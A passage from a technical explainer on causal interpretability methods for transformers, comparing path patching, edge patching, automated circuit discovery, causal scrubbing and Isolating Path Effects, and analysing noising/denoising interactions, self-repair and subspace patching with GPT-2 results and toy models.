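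The unexplained effect compares the outputs prompt by prompt before averaging, so an increase on one prompt cannot cancel a decrease on another. Wang and colleagues average the score difference first, which allows such cancellation. Averaging first can help researchers remove a general preference for common or recent words, but it can also make an incomplete hypothesis look good.

### Why nobody has to build the tree

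At a single token position, the tree for GPT-2 Small contains about 95 quadrillion routes through the twelve layers. In each layer, a route can go through one of 12 heads or skip them, then go through the feedforward layer or skip it. This gives 13 × 2 = 26 options per layer and 26¹² routes. If we also distinguish the query, key and value inputs of each head, there are 74 options per layer and about 3 × 10²² routes. Routes that move between positions add many more.

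A program can avoid building the tree because most of its branches are identical. Two copies of a component have the same output if the same mixture of prompts reaches them, so it is enough to compute each distinct version once. Suppose only the route from x directly into f₁ is important. The tree then computes

x′ + f₀(x′) + f₁(x + f₀(x′))

and the program can calculate f₀(x′) once and use it twice.

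This saving depends on giving all the unimportant routes the same source prompt, which also makes the result easier to interpret. Suppose three components compute the same function f and the network averages their outputs. If they share a source prompt x′, the average is f(x′), a value the network could produce on an ordinary run. If each has a different source prompt, the average may not match the value for any single prompt, and later layers may respond to it in unusual ways.

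### What the induction heads turned out to use

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their method on induction, the completion of a repeated sequence. Given "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", GPT-2 strongly predicts "athan". Elhage and colleagues had explained this behaviour with two attention heads. At each position, a previous-token head records which token came before. When "N" appears again, an induction head attends to the position whose recorded predecessor is "N" and copies the token there, "athan".

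The test model had two layers with eight attention heads each and no feedforward layers. Its attention patterns suggested that head 0.0 was a previous-token head and that heads 1.5 and 1.6 were induction heads. The base prompts were the first 300 tokens of 100,000 web texts that the model had not seen in training, and each source prompt was another text chosen at random. The output was the model's loss on the next token, which is high when the model gives that token a low probability. Replacing all routes through the two induction heads changed the loss by 0.702 per token on average, and this change counted as 0% explained.

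The initial hypothesis had a part for each of the induction heads' inputs:

- The value depends only on the token being copied, which reaches the induction head directly.
- The query depends only on the current token, also directly.
- The key depends only on what the previous-token head supplies.

These parts explained 64.1%, 48.7% and 53.3% of the effect when tested one at a time with the other two inputs left intact, but only 28.2% together. The simple account of induction therefore did not explain most of what the two heads were doing in this model.

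Three rounds of refinement followed:

| Hypothesis | What it adds or changes | Proportion explained |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | Direct value and query, key through the previous-token head | 28.2% |
| Positional | Information about the same tokens that arrives through other first-layer heads | 48.6% |
| Long | Up to three recent tokens in the query and key | 55.2% |
| Final | Routes that let head 1.5 favour tokens that tend to repeat | 73.5% |

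The positional version takes into account that several first-layer heads attend partly to their own position. Their output there is another encoding of the same token, which the induction heads could have learned to read. Adding these routes raised the score for the value to 86.2% and for the query to 72.6%. The researchers had also added routes for the key, but its score rose only to 55.8%, which suggested that tokens further back mattered. Head 0.6 attends to several recent tokens, so the model may match a longer sequence before copying what followed it.

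Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues looked at individual tokens to find what was still missing. The patched model did worse on names such as "Newport" when they had already appeared, even when no sequence was repeated. They concluded that head 1.5 also does what they call parroting, which raises the probability of any earlier token that tends to recur. This fits their results on narrower sets of tokens, where the long hypothesis explained about 76% of the effect where induction helps, but only 46% for less common tokens that had appeared before. Adding routes for parroting brought the overall score to 73.5%.

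Part of the rise from 28.2% to 73.5% came from broadening the hypothesis. The final version describes what these two heads do on web text, and only some of that is induction. More than a quarter of the effect remains unexplained, even in a two-layer model.

### The same method on GPT-2

In a second experiment, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 XL the prompt "The organization estimates that [N]-", with N between 0 and 100. The models tend to continue with a number somewhat larger than N, and round numbers are especially likely. To find which heads use N, they tested each head by sending the source value along every route through it. This is the same as replacing the head's output, so the experiment needed only ordinary activation patching.

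The experiment compared two sources for patching. Patching from a prompt with a different number implicated fewer heads than adding random noise to the input. The probability that GPT-2 Small continued the prompt with a number was 88.1%. Noise lowered this to 82.5% when it affected head 5.6 and to 83.9% when it affected head 6.1, while patching either head from a prompt with another number left it at about 88%. These heads may help the model detect that the word before the hyphen is a number, without affecting which number comes next.

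When other numbers are used as sources, such heads correctly count as unimportant to the choice of number. In GPT-2 Small, the hypothesis that only routes through heads 8.8 and 9.1 matter explained 72.8%. It made no claim about feedforward layers. Keeping 8 of the model's 144 heads explained 98.0%.

### Replacing the value on one connection

Most automated methods work with connections instead of complete routes. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) define edge patching as computing the model normally up to a component, replacing one of that component's inputs, and then computing the component and everything after it. Replacing a component's output in every connection that leaves it is the same as patching the component itself.

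If the inserted value comes from a source run, edge patching estimates the path-specific effect of all routes that use the connection. In the refusal graph, only the target route uses H→R, so patching this connection isolates the route. In a full model, many more routes share a connection. By the same count as before, a connection from a head in layer 5 of GPT-2 Small to a head in layer 8 lies on about 400 billion routes at one position.

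Edge patching usually treats feedforward layers as separate nodes in the graph, so patching the connection between two heads excludes routes through the feedforward layers between them. Wang and colleagues' original path patching procedure includes those routes. The two methods can therefore give different results for the same pair of heads without either being wrong.

Conmy and colleagues use edge patching in their algorithm for automated circuit discovery. The algorithm starts with the whole graph and works from the output towards the input. At each component, it tests each incoming connection by replacing its value with the one from the source run. If this increases the KL divergence from the full model's output by less than a chosen threshold, the algorithm removes the connection permanently. In GPT-2 Small, it reduced about 32,000 connections to 68 on a task of choosing a year later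 than a given one. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

When the algorithm tests a connection, the connections it has already removed still carry source values. The score is therefore the added effect of patching that connection, which depends on the earlier removals, just as a route's share of the refusal depended on which routes were already on. In their induction experiment, Conmy and colleagues found that the order in which the algorithm tried the connections affected the results. Barez and colleagues omit this dependence when they summarise the test as a comparison between the full model and the model with one connection patched.

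They also built a small transformer in which either of two heads was enough to produce the output. The algorithm removed the first head's connection because the second head could still produce the output. It then kept the second head's connection, so it reported only one of the two.

The finished circuit is easier to interpret than the individual scores. To evaluate it, Conmy and colleagues give every connection outside the circuit its value from an ordinary source run. Only routes that lie entirely inside the circuit therefore carry the base prompt, and all other routes carry the source prompt. This is Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' test, with every route inside the circuit treated as important. The final divergence measures the combined effect of all the routes that leave the circuit, but it does not show how much each route inside contributes to the remaining behaviour.

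Testing every connection takes many forward passes. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) offers a faster approximation, edge attribution patching. It multiplies the change in what a connection would carry by the gradient of the output measure, the rate at which the measure responds to a very small change in what the connection carries. One calculation can give the gradients for all connections, so each connection doesn't need its own patched run.

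The approximation is exact when the response is a straight line. Suppose instead that R = X + H and Y = R², and that X and H are both 1 on the harmful request. Sending the benign value of H to R lowers R from 2 to 1 and Y from 4 to 1, a fall of 3. The gradient at R = 2 is 4, so edge attribution patching predicts a fall of 4. The error is more serious when the response has levelled off. In the transformer with two sufficient heads, a gradient-based method that Conmy and colleagues tested found neither head.

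### Testing what a component represents

Path patching can test which routes matter. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, can also test a theory about what information those routes carry. If H represents only whether a request is harmful, then replacing its value on one harmful request with its value on any other should make no difference. Causal scrubbing makes many such replacements throughout the tree and checks whether the model behaves as before.

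Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe path patching as a simpler special case of causal scrubbing that makes no claims about which prompts are interchangeable. Each path patching test needs only a base prompt and a source prompt, while causal scrubbing generally draws more. Because causal scrubbing draws these prompts separately, fewer branches of the tree can share calculations. Conmy and colleagues consider it impractical for complicated hypotheses because each of exponentially many routes may need part of a forward pass.

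Because its draws are random, causal scrubbing estimates the average damage from replacements that should be harmless under the theory, which is a different quantity from a route's effect. For the previous section's two networks with H labelled "low" or "high", it would correctly reject the claim that R depends only on the label. But like the other tests with random sources, it could not distinguish the two networks.

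### Following a change along one route

Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) developed Isolating Path Effects (IPE), a method that measures the effects of single routes and searches for the ones that matter. They object that edge patching mixes the effects of all routes that share a connection. IPE instead calculates how a change in one component's output alters the next component's output, and passes only that alteration along the route.

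For a route through components a, b and c to the output, let x_a, x_b and x_c be their inputs on the base prompt and x_a′ the input to a on the source prompt. The changes are

Δa = f_a(x_a′) − f_a(x_a)

Δb = f_b(x_b + Δa) − f_b(x_b)

Δc = f_c(x_c + Δb) − f_c(x_c)

The procedure adds the last change to the final residual stream, from which the model computes its scores. Every component on the route receives base values from everywhere else, so this gives the path-specific effect of that route alone. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' tree gives the same result if the hypothesis marks only this route as unimportant. Isolating Path Effects computes this effect by running only the components on the route instead of the whole model. A second version replaces the first change with −f_a(x_a), which removes the route's starting signal without a source prompt.

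The method isolates the route, but its estimate still depends on the background. In the multiplication example, the estimate is 0 with the benign request as the background and −1 with the harmful one, the same as in the three-run procedure.

Testing every route would take too long, so the search starts at the output and extends routes backwards one component at a time. It estimates the effect of an incomplete route by changing the whole output of its earliest component. If this effect falls below a threshold, the search stops extending the route. Brunello and colleagues assume that no complete route contributes more than the incomplete route it extends. This can fail if two routes enter the same component and cancel, like the pill's two effects on thrombosis. The incomplete route would then have almost no effect, and the search would miss both complete routes.

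On the task with Mary and John, the search recovered 97.5% of the components in Wang and colleagues' circuit, with the Negative Name Movers left out of the comparison, but only 47.6% of the connections. These figures don't count whatever else the search included. Brunello and colleagues also entered their method in a benchmark for finding circuits, which scores performance (higher is better) and distance from the full model (lower is better):

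| Method | GPT-2 Small, names task | Qwen-2.5, names task | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.28 / 0.72 | 0.27 / 0.73 |
| Edge patching with source prompts | 2.30 / 0.02 | 1.21 / 0.49 | 0.85 / 0.36 |
| Isolating Path Effects, removal | 0.72 / 0.28 | 0.42 / 0.58 | 0.47 / 0.53 |
| Isolating Path Effects, source prompts | 2.24 / 0.02 | 0.35 / 0.57 | 0.45 / 0.54 |

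With source prompts, the method nearly matched edge patching on GPT-2 Small but did much worse on Qwen-2.5, which has more layers. Brunello and colleagues suspect their search found too few connections there. It would find more with a lower threshold, but the computation required grows exponentially, and they consider the current version unsuitable for much larger models.

The benchmark is also a poor test of whether the method isolates routes, because it accepts only scores for connections. Brunello and colleagues had to score each connection by summing the scores of all the routes that used it, which combined routes the method had separated.

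### The procedures compared

In this table, "base" and "source" refer to values from ordinary runs on those prompts.

| Procedure | What it holds fixed | What it recomputes | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original path patching (Wang and colleagues) | All heads except the sender, at base, until the change reaches the receivers | Feedforward layers and normalisation before the receivers, then everything after them | Effect of all routes from the sender to a receiver with no other head in between |
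| Path patching on a tree (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | The base prompt on important routes and the source prompt on the rest | Each component, once for every distinct mixture of prompts that reaches it | Joint effect of all unimportant routes, or of one route if only one is unimportant |
| Edge patching (Li and Janson) | The receiver's other inputs, at base | The receiver and everything after it | Effect of all routes that use the connection |
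| Automated circuit discovery (Conmy and colleagues) | Connections already removed, at source | Everything affected by the next removal | Added effect of removing a connection after the earlier removals |
| Edge attribution patching | All activations, at base or source | Nothing; it uses gradients | Straight-line approximation to the effect of edge patching |
| Causal scrubbing | The information that each component carries under the theory | Components throughout the tree, with newly drawn prompts | Average damage from replacements that should be harmless |
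| Isolating Path Effects (Brunello and colleagues) | All inputs from outside the route, at base | Only the components on the route and the final scores | Effect of one route against the base prompt |

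## How routes interact, and why their effects do not add up

A path patching result depends on both which routes are patched and which prompt supplies the background. Researchers usually call the prompt that produces the behaviour clean and its counterpart corrupted. In the refusal example, the harmful request is the clean prompt because it leads to a refusal, and the benign request is the corrupted one. Noising inserts corrupted values into a clean run and measures how much of the behaviour disappears, while denoising inserts clean values into a corrupted run and measures how much appears.

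Heimersheim and Nanda use two logic gates to explain why neither noising nor denoising can replace the other. If component C is active only when both A and B are active, noising A alone switches C off, but denoising A alone changes nothing. If either A or B is enough to activate C, only denoising A has an effect.

They also describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron turns the combination into "Prize". Noising finds both words, the head, and the neuron. Denoising finds only the neuron, because the neuron's clean output already reflects the earlier parts' contributions.

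### The interaction term

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues express this difference between noising and denoising as an equation. Write 1 for the clean prompt, 0 for the corrupted prompt and M for the component. The two effects are

noising effect = Y(1) − Y(1, M(0))

denoising effect = Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0)

Subtracting the second from the first gives the interaction term:

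INT = Y(1) − Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(1)) + Y(0)

The noising effect is therefore the denoising effect plus INT. INT measures how much more M contributes when the rest of the model has clean values than when it has corrupted ones. If we count an active C as 1, INT is +1 for the gate that needs both inputs and −1 for the gate that needs only one.

The same subtraction works for any set of routes. In the multiplication example, the target route contributes 0 against the benign background and 1 against the harmful one, so its interaction with the other routes is 1 − 0 = 1.

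The interaction also explains why separately measured effects don't add up to the total. The total effect has three parts:

Y(1) − Y(0) = denoising effect + direct effect + INT

where the direct effect, Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0), is the contribution of everything that bypasses M. If we measure M and its bypass separately from the corrupted prompt, the sum leaves INT out. If we measure both from the clean prompt, the sum counts INT twice.

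### Conflicting names

With the corrupted prompt as the reference, Pearl's natural indirect effect is the denoising effect. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele calls it the pure indirect effect, or PIE. Vaidyanathan and colleagues adopt his term and use "natural indirect effect", or NIE, for the noising effect, so their NIE is not Pearl's. Some epidemiologists also use the term this way. *The mediating role of the venules between smoking and ischemic stroke*, for example, combines the PIE and the interaction into a "natural indirect effect".

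| | Denoising effect | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pearl | Natural indirect effect | Natural indirect effect of the reverse change, with the sign flipped |
| VanderWeele | Pure indirect effect | Total indirect effect |
| Vaidyanathan and colleagues | PIE | NIE |

Pearl had already proved in 2001 that the total effect of a change equals its direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change. In the terms used here, the total effect is the direct effect plus the noising effect.

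Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that denoising gives a path-specific effect. Their proof works equally well with the prompts exchanged, so noising gives one too, with every bypass held at its clean value. The interaction is the difference between these two effects, not an error in either one. The paper instead describes the PIE as the effect that flows exclusively through the component, and the interaction as something extra that noising includes.

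### How large the interaction can be

The size of the interaction depends on how far the change of prompt moves the component's output, how far it moves the bypass, and how strongly the rest of the network curves. Let δ_M and δ_B be the changes in the outputs of the component and its bypass. Let K be the matrix of second derivatives of Y with respect to the residual stream, which describes how the slope of Y changes from place to place. In the four runs, the stream takes four values that form the corners of a parallelogram. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that, for smooth networks,

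INT = δ_Mᵀ K̄ δ_B

where K̄ is the average of K over the parallelogram. It follows that

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · (the largest curvature in the parallelogram)

In the earlier example with R = X + H and Y = R², the harmful request moves each of the two inputs to R by 1. The second derivative of R² is 2, so the interaction is 1 × 2 × 1 = 2. This matches the difference in what the route through H adds to Y, which is 3 when the other input is on and 1 when it is off.

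The interaction is zero if changing the prompt leaves either the component or its bypass unaffected, or if their effects on Y add. Large activation changes do not guarantee a large interaction, because the formula gives only an upper limit on the interaction's size.

The choice of output measure can also introduce nonlinearity. In the earlier example, two routes each added 2 to the log-probability difference and interacted only on the probability scale.

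To test the formula, Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the outputs of six attention heads in GPT-2 Small from their clean values towards their corrupted ones. The interaction grew roughly in proportion to how far the outputs had moved.

They also examined 129 small transformers made with Tracr, a compiler that converts programs into transformer weights. In 99 of them, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. Tracr stores each of a program's variables in a separate part of the residual stream, and each operation receives only the variables it needs. A component and its bypass therefore interact only if a later operation combines them, for example by comparing two counts. Researchers use these compiled models to test circuit-finding methods because the correct circuit is already known. A method that ignores interactions could do well on such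 a test and still fail on a model trained on text.

### When noising and denoising rank heads differently

In trained models, noising and denoising can produce nearly identical or almost unrelated rankings of attention heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they have no overall relationship.

| Task | Change that produces the corrupted prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
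|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | Singular noun to plural, or the reverse | GPT-2 Small | 0.996 |
| Mary and John | Swap the two names | GPT-2 Small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | Change the gendered word | GPT-2 Small | 0.603 |
| Choosing a later year | Replace the year's last two digits with 01 | GPT-2 Small | 0.513 |
| Mary and John | Use three unrelated names | GPT-2 Small | 0.509 |
| Mary and John | Use three unrelated names | GPT-2 Medium | 0.15 |
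| Choosing a later year | Replace the year's last two digits with 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The two Mary and John results for GPT-2 Small give the clearest comparison because only the corrupted prompt differs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the pattern to how similar the prompts are in meaning. But the number of changed words is a poor measure of similarity in meaning, since the corrupted prompt in the year task differs by only two digits. Similarity also can't explain why larger models show less agreement on the same tasks.

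A rank correlation gives every head equal weight, including the many that do almost nothing, so some of the disagreement could come from reshuffling heads whose effects are close to zero. But the results for individual heads show that the disagreement also affects important ones. These results are averages over 1,000 pairs of prompts about Mary and John, with three unrelated names in each corrupted prompt. The unit is the difference between the two names' scores.

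| Head in GPT-2 Small | Group | Denoising | Interaction | Noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name Mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 |
| 9.6 | Name Mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 |
| 4.11 | Previous Token | +0.001 | +0.451 | +0.451 |
| 8.6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 |
| 10.7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 |

Head 9.9 has the largest effect of all 144 heads when its clean output is inserted into a corrupted run (denoising), but it ranks only twelfth when its corrupted output is inserted into a clean run (noising). Head 9.6's measured contribution even changes sign, because both insertions increase the model's preference for "Mary", though noising does so only slightly.

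Denoising misses a different set of heads. Noising ranks all nine Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token heads in the top 26, the number of heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit, while denoising ranks only one of them there, head 5.5 at nineteenth. Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain that the corrupted prompt repeats no name, so the mechanism for detecting repetition has nothing to detect.

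The corrupted prompt also doesn't normally contain the name "Mary", so restoring the signal that a name is repeated can't help a later head copy "Mary". The near-zero denoising effects therefore reflect the choice of prompts and don't show that these heads are unimportant.

The denoising effects also vary widely across prompt pairs. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation was larger than the average effect.

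### Interactions within groups

When researchers remove several components together, the components can also interact with each other. For two components A and B,

effect of noising both = effect of noising A + effect of noising B + xINT(A, B)

The cross-interaction, xINT, is the change in A's noising effect when B already has its corrupted value or, equally, the change in B's effect when A already has its corrupted value. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the joint effect of a larger group is the sum of the separate noising effects plus one such term for every subset of two or more components. A group of n components has 2ⁿ − n − 1 of these subsets, or about 67 million for a circuit of 26 heads.

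One group-level term is sometimes enough to explain a strange result. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small with corrupted values lowered the score difference by 3.68, but replacing only the 26 heads in the circuit lowered it by 4.75. Replacing all the heads lowered it less on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs.

The other 118 heads account for the difference. Corrupting them lowers the score difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is already corrupted, so these heads favor "Mary" in the first case and "John" in the second. The cross-interaction between the two groups is −2.52, and 4.75 + 1.44 − 2.52 gives the total up to rounding.

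A negative cross-interaction can also arise when components form a chain. All 36 pairings of an S-Inhibition head with a Duplicate Token, Induction or Previous Token head had one, ranging from −0.004 to −0.503. The S-Inhibition heads depend on information from the earlier heads, so disrupting one head in a pair reduces the further damage from disrupting the other, and adding their separate effects counts some of the same damage twice.

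Redundant components show the opposite pattern. When GPT-2 Small has to choose a later year, its feedforward layers 1 and 2, counting from 0, partly do the same work. Replacing a layer's output with an average over corrupted prompts lowered performance by 0.374 for layer 1 and 0.517 for layer 2. Replacing both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. Testing one layer at a time therefore underestimates their combined effect.

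### Interaction without a recanting witness

Vaidyanathan and colleagues use the recanting witness to introduce these interactions. They argue that the residual stream guarantees a witness for every component, and that this is reason to suspect that patching doesn't isolate the component's effect. We can check the claim about the residual stream against the definition by Avin and colleagues.

The residual stream just before an attention head in the middle of a model affects the output through two routes. One passes through the head, and the other bypasses it, because each layer adds its output to the stream. Isolating the head's effect requires the stream to carry its clean value on the route through the head and its corrupted value on the bypass. The stream is therefore a recanting witness, as the paper claims, provided that the graph includes it as a separate node.

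The first layer is an exception because the stream before it contains only the token vectors, which can't be a witness if they are the cause.

Whether there is a recanting witness also depends on how we draw the graph. We could keep only the prompt, one head and the output, and treat all other computations as part of the arrows between them. The head then has a single arrow to the output, so no variable is a recanting witness. Leaving out the other variables doesn't create a hidden common cause, because the network has no noise. The same four runs determine the interaction in both graphs, so it can't depend on whether there is a witness.

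A model with only two routes makes the same point:

M = X

Y = X·M

The routes are X→Y and X→M→Y, and M can't be a recanting witness because it has only one arrow to Y.

| Run | Y |
|---|---|
| X = 1, no patch | 1 |
| X = 1, with M from X = 0 | 0 |
| X = 0, with M from X = 1 | 0 |
| X = 0, no patch | 0 |

The noising effect of M is 1, the denoising effect is 0 and the interaction is 1. Pearl's example of a patient for whom the drug and the aspirin work only together has the same structure. If the noise terms are independent, even experiments on people could identify both effects.

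A model can also have a recanting witness without any interaction between routes. In models A and B, H is a recanting witness for the target route, but the route has the same effect against either background because both models are weighted sums.

| | Effects add up | Effects interact |
|---|---|---|
| No recanting witness | M = X, Y = X + M | M = X, Y = X·M |
| H is a recanting witness for the target route | Models A and B | The multiplication example |

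We can get both values of a witness by rerunning the network, but the interaction remains because it is a property of the function that computes Y from its inputs.

### Self-repair and pinned components

Noising can miss an important component if a later one compensates for its removal. Researchers call this self-repair, or the Hydra effect. Heimersheim and Nanda report that in the 2023 study that named the Hydra effect, later components made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

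Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, compares self-repair to preemption, a standard puzzle in philosophy. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it first. Billy's rock would have broken it otherwise, so whether the bottle breaks doesn't depend on Suzy's throw, even though her throw caused the break. Mueller expects simple patching to find the primary component but not its backup. This is right only if the backup compensates incompletely, because a perfect backup would hide the primary component too.

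Suppose P is a primary component, B is its backup, and

P = X

B = 0.7·X·(1 − P)

Y = P + B

On the clean prompt (X = 1), P and Y are 1 and B is 0. On the corrupted prompt (X = 0), all three are 0. Noising P makes B rise to 0.7, so Y falls by only 0.3, whereas denoising P raises Y by 1. The interaction is −0.7, the negative of the amount of self-repair. Noising B has no effect because B is 0 on both prompts.

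We can reveal the full effect of P either by noising P and B together or by noising P while holding B at 0, its value in the unpatched clean run. Both methods lower Y from 1 to 0. In the second case, B is a pinned component, which is a downstream component held at its unpatched value so that it can't compensate.

*Slaying the Hydra*, a later paper led by Vaidyanathan and Rafal Urbaniak, applies pinning to the Name Mover heads in GPT-2 Small. Without pinning, the backup heads as a group had a noising effect of 0.74 and the primary heads 0.14. With pinning, the primary heads had an effect of 1.16 and the backup heads 0.60, which is the order one would expect from their roles in the circuit.

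The paper's own name for pinned components is "witnesses", but a recanting witness must carry two different values, while a pinned component keeps one.

Pinning also changes which routes the experiment measures. It blocks a backup's unwanted response, but it removes part of the effect we want to measure if the pinned component normally carries the signal. In model A, which has neither self-repair nor interaction, pinning R blocks the target route and reduces the effect of H from 4 to 1.

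Researchers rarely know in advance which later components are backups, so *Slaying the Hydra* averages over many randomly chosen sets of pinned components. This average can help rank heads, but it may not equal the effect in any single experiment. The same is true of an average over the orders in which routes are switched on.

The paper also introduces JuntaLearner, a method that searches for important groups of heads, with or without pinning. The tests covered five tasks on each of three models and used three measures:

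- how much of the behaviour a circuit preserves when everything outside it is corrupted
- how much of the behaviour disappears when the circuit itself is corrupted
- how far that loss exceeds the damage to other tasks

Pinning every eligible component lowered all three scores on GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen3-1.7B, it improved the third score and lowered the other two. The scores may have dropped because the tests pinned nothing, so the search and the evaluation measured different effects. The pins may also have blocked the effects of heads that work mainly through later heads, as the S-Inhibition heads do.

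Searching over groups helped more consistently. Starting with large groups and gradually shrinking them gave better scores on all three models than training on single heads throughout. But with one fixed configuration per model, the method averaged 0.65 for removal, 0.59 for preservation and 0.48 for specificity, compared with 0.64, 0.59 and 0.47 for ranking heads by their separate noising effects. Ignoring group interactions during the search therefore lowered the average scores only slightly in these tests. The advantage was clearer on Llama-3.1-8B, the largest model, where JuntaLearner also took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task instead of 97.

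A negative interaction doesn't prove that a head has a backup or is one. The four backup heads that behave most like Name Movers all have negative interactions with the rest of the model, yet Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of them had about the same effect whether or not the Name Movers were working. By contrast, the noising effect of head 10.2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the Name Movers' values were corrupted, although its interaction term was only −0.07. To find out whether one component backs up another, researchers have to patch the two together.

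### Whether to remove interaction or report it

Researchers who want to describe each component separately have good reason to remove interactions, because a statement such as "this head contributes 0.3" is less useful if the head contributes 2.6 in another context. Vaidyanathan and colleagues accept that a truly modular description must explain and control for interactions, but they note that only a full search over combinations is guaranteed to do so, and such a search is impractical in large models.

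The easier ways of removing interaction also remove information. Denoising alone would miss most of the heads that detect the repeated name. Using a corrupted prompt more similar to the original reduces the interaction, but it can cause noising to miss the same heads too. When the corrupted prompt swaps Mary and John, none of the four Induction heads rank in the top 26 under noising, whereas with three unrelated names, one of them ranks second.

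Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, argue that an interaction can reveal how a disease works. For example, acid reflux can inflame the oesophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer. In their simplified account, the inflammation heals if the reflux stops, so it causes cancer only while the reflux continues, and the effect is entirely due to the interaction between the two. Radiation can permanently damage the ovaries or testes and cause infertility even after the exposure ends, so that effect needs no interaction. A doctor would want to know which kind of damage a patient has, because removing the original cause helps only if the damage can heal.

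The same distinction matters for refusal. A model may need a feature to refuse the harmful request even though activating that feature alone won't make it refuse the benign one. A single number would not show both facts.

An interaction term can still be hard to interpret. The Induction heads and the Negative Name Movers both have positive interactions with the rest of GPT-2 Small. The Induction heads help the later heads find the right name, while the Negative Name Movers lower the right name's score, and do so less when the rest of the model has clean values. The cross-interaction with the S-Inhibition heads is negative for the Induction heads and positive for the Negative Name Movers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues could interpret these patterns partly because Wang and colleagues had already grouped the heads by testing combinations. In an unfamiliar circuit, the interaction would show that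 context matters but not which other components are responsible.

For circuit searches, Mueller recommends testing both the removal and the activation of each component, and keeping the component if removing it weakens the behaviour or activating it produces the behaviour. This would find both kinds of gate, but it could still miss a component that matters only in combination with others.

For a claim about one route, it is better to report both effects and their difference, because doing so requires little extra computation. Performing the three-run procedure in both directions takes six runs for the target route, with two unpatched runs on the harmful and benign requests and two patched runs in each direction.

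## Patched states that no prompt produces

To isolate the target route, the three-run procedure sets R to the value it would have if the intent were harmful, while Y still receives an H that indicates benign intent. The calculation is exact, but real text may never produce this pair of values, and the network may respond to the pair differently than it does to any real text.

An invented model shows how far the result can be from ordinary behaviour:

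H = X

R = H

Y = R + 5·max(0, R − H)

R equals H on every prompt, so the last term is 0, and changing the request from benign to harmful raises Y by 1. If only the target route carries the harmful value, R is 1 but the H that Y receives is 0, so Y is 6. The path-specific effect is therefore 6, of which 5 comes from a computation that no prompt triggers.

Any patch that replaces only part of the network's state can create such a mixture. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) point out in *Whose Effect Is It?* that replacing every position of one layer gives exactly the total effect, because the later layers then process the source prompt as usual. A smaller patch leaves some base values in place, but there may still be a prompt that produces the resulting mixture. For example, a harmless question about a crime novel might contain enough alarming words to raise R while H stays low. Whether such prompts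 exist depends on the model.

### Can an unnatural intervention reveal a mechanism?

One can argue that effects measured in unnatural states are meaningless. Training adjusts a network's responses to the states that its training text produces. Its responses to other states are by-products of the weights and may not explain why the model declined to write a threatening letter. In the model above, the extra term played no part in the refusal, so an effect of 6 is a poor explanation of it.

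The reply is that experiments often have to separate things that normally occur together. Suppose R still equals H on every prompt, but

Y = H + k(R − H)

All values of k give the same outputs on every prompt, so we can't determine k from ordinary text. If we use patching to send the harmful value along the target route alone, Y changes by k, and we can measure that change.

The objection concerns how the model produces its behaviour on real prompts, where k makes no difference, while the reply concerns what would happen if someone changed the network. An engineer who plans to suppress R needs to know k, because setting R to 0 on the harmful request lowers Y by k.

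### The dispute over subspace patching

Researchers argued about a concrete case in 2023 and 2024. It involved distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction until patching along it makes the model give the answer a researcher expects. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, warned that DAS can find directions that work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. They illustrated this with a small network that copies its input:

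h = (x, 0, x)

y = 2h₂ + h₃

The signal travels through h₃. The value of h₁ varies with the input but can't affect the output, while h₂ could affect the output but is always 0. If we patch h₃ from another input, x′, the output becomes x′. But patching along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ has the same result. It changes h to

((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x)

which gives y = (x′ − x) + x = x′. The patch uses the variation in h₁ to activate h₂, which no input can do.

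Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern when GPT-2 Small had to choose between the names Mary and John. Patching a DAS direction inside the layer 8 feedforward layer reduced the difference between their scores by 46.7%, while patching all of that layer's hidden activations increased it by 8%. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that can't affect the layer's output, the reduction shrank to 13.5%.

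A DAS direction in the residual stream passed a similar test. Patching along it reduced the score difference by 140.7%, or by 127.5% when the part that does not affect the Name Mover heads' queries was removed. A reduction of more than 100% means that the model gave the wrong name a higher score on average. Makelov and colleagues therefore considered this direction a real representation of the names' positions and the feedforward direction an illusion.

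In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion". They saw such directions as reflecting the network's causal structure, and showed that the test would also reject h₃ in the small network. Only 20% of the h₃ direction's effect remains after removing the part that the output weights ignore. They also noted that the feedforward direction in GPT-2 Small changed the model's answer on only 4.2% of prompts, and interpreted this as a failure to find any relevant structure.

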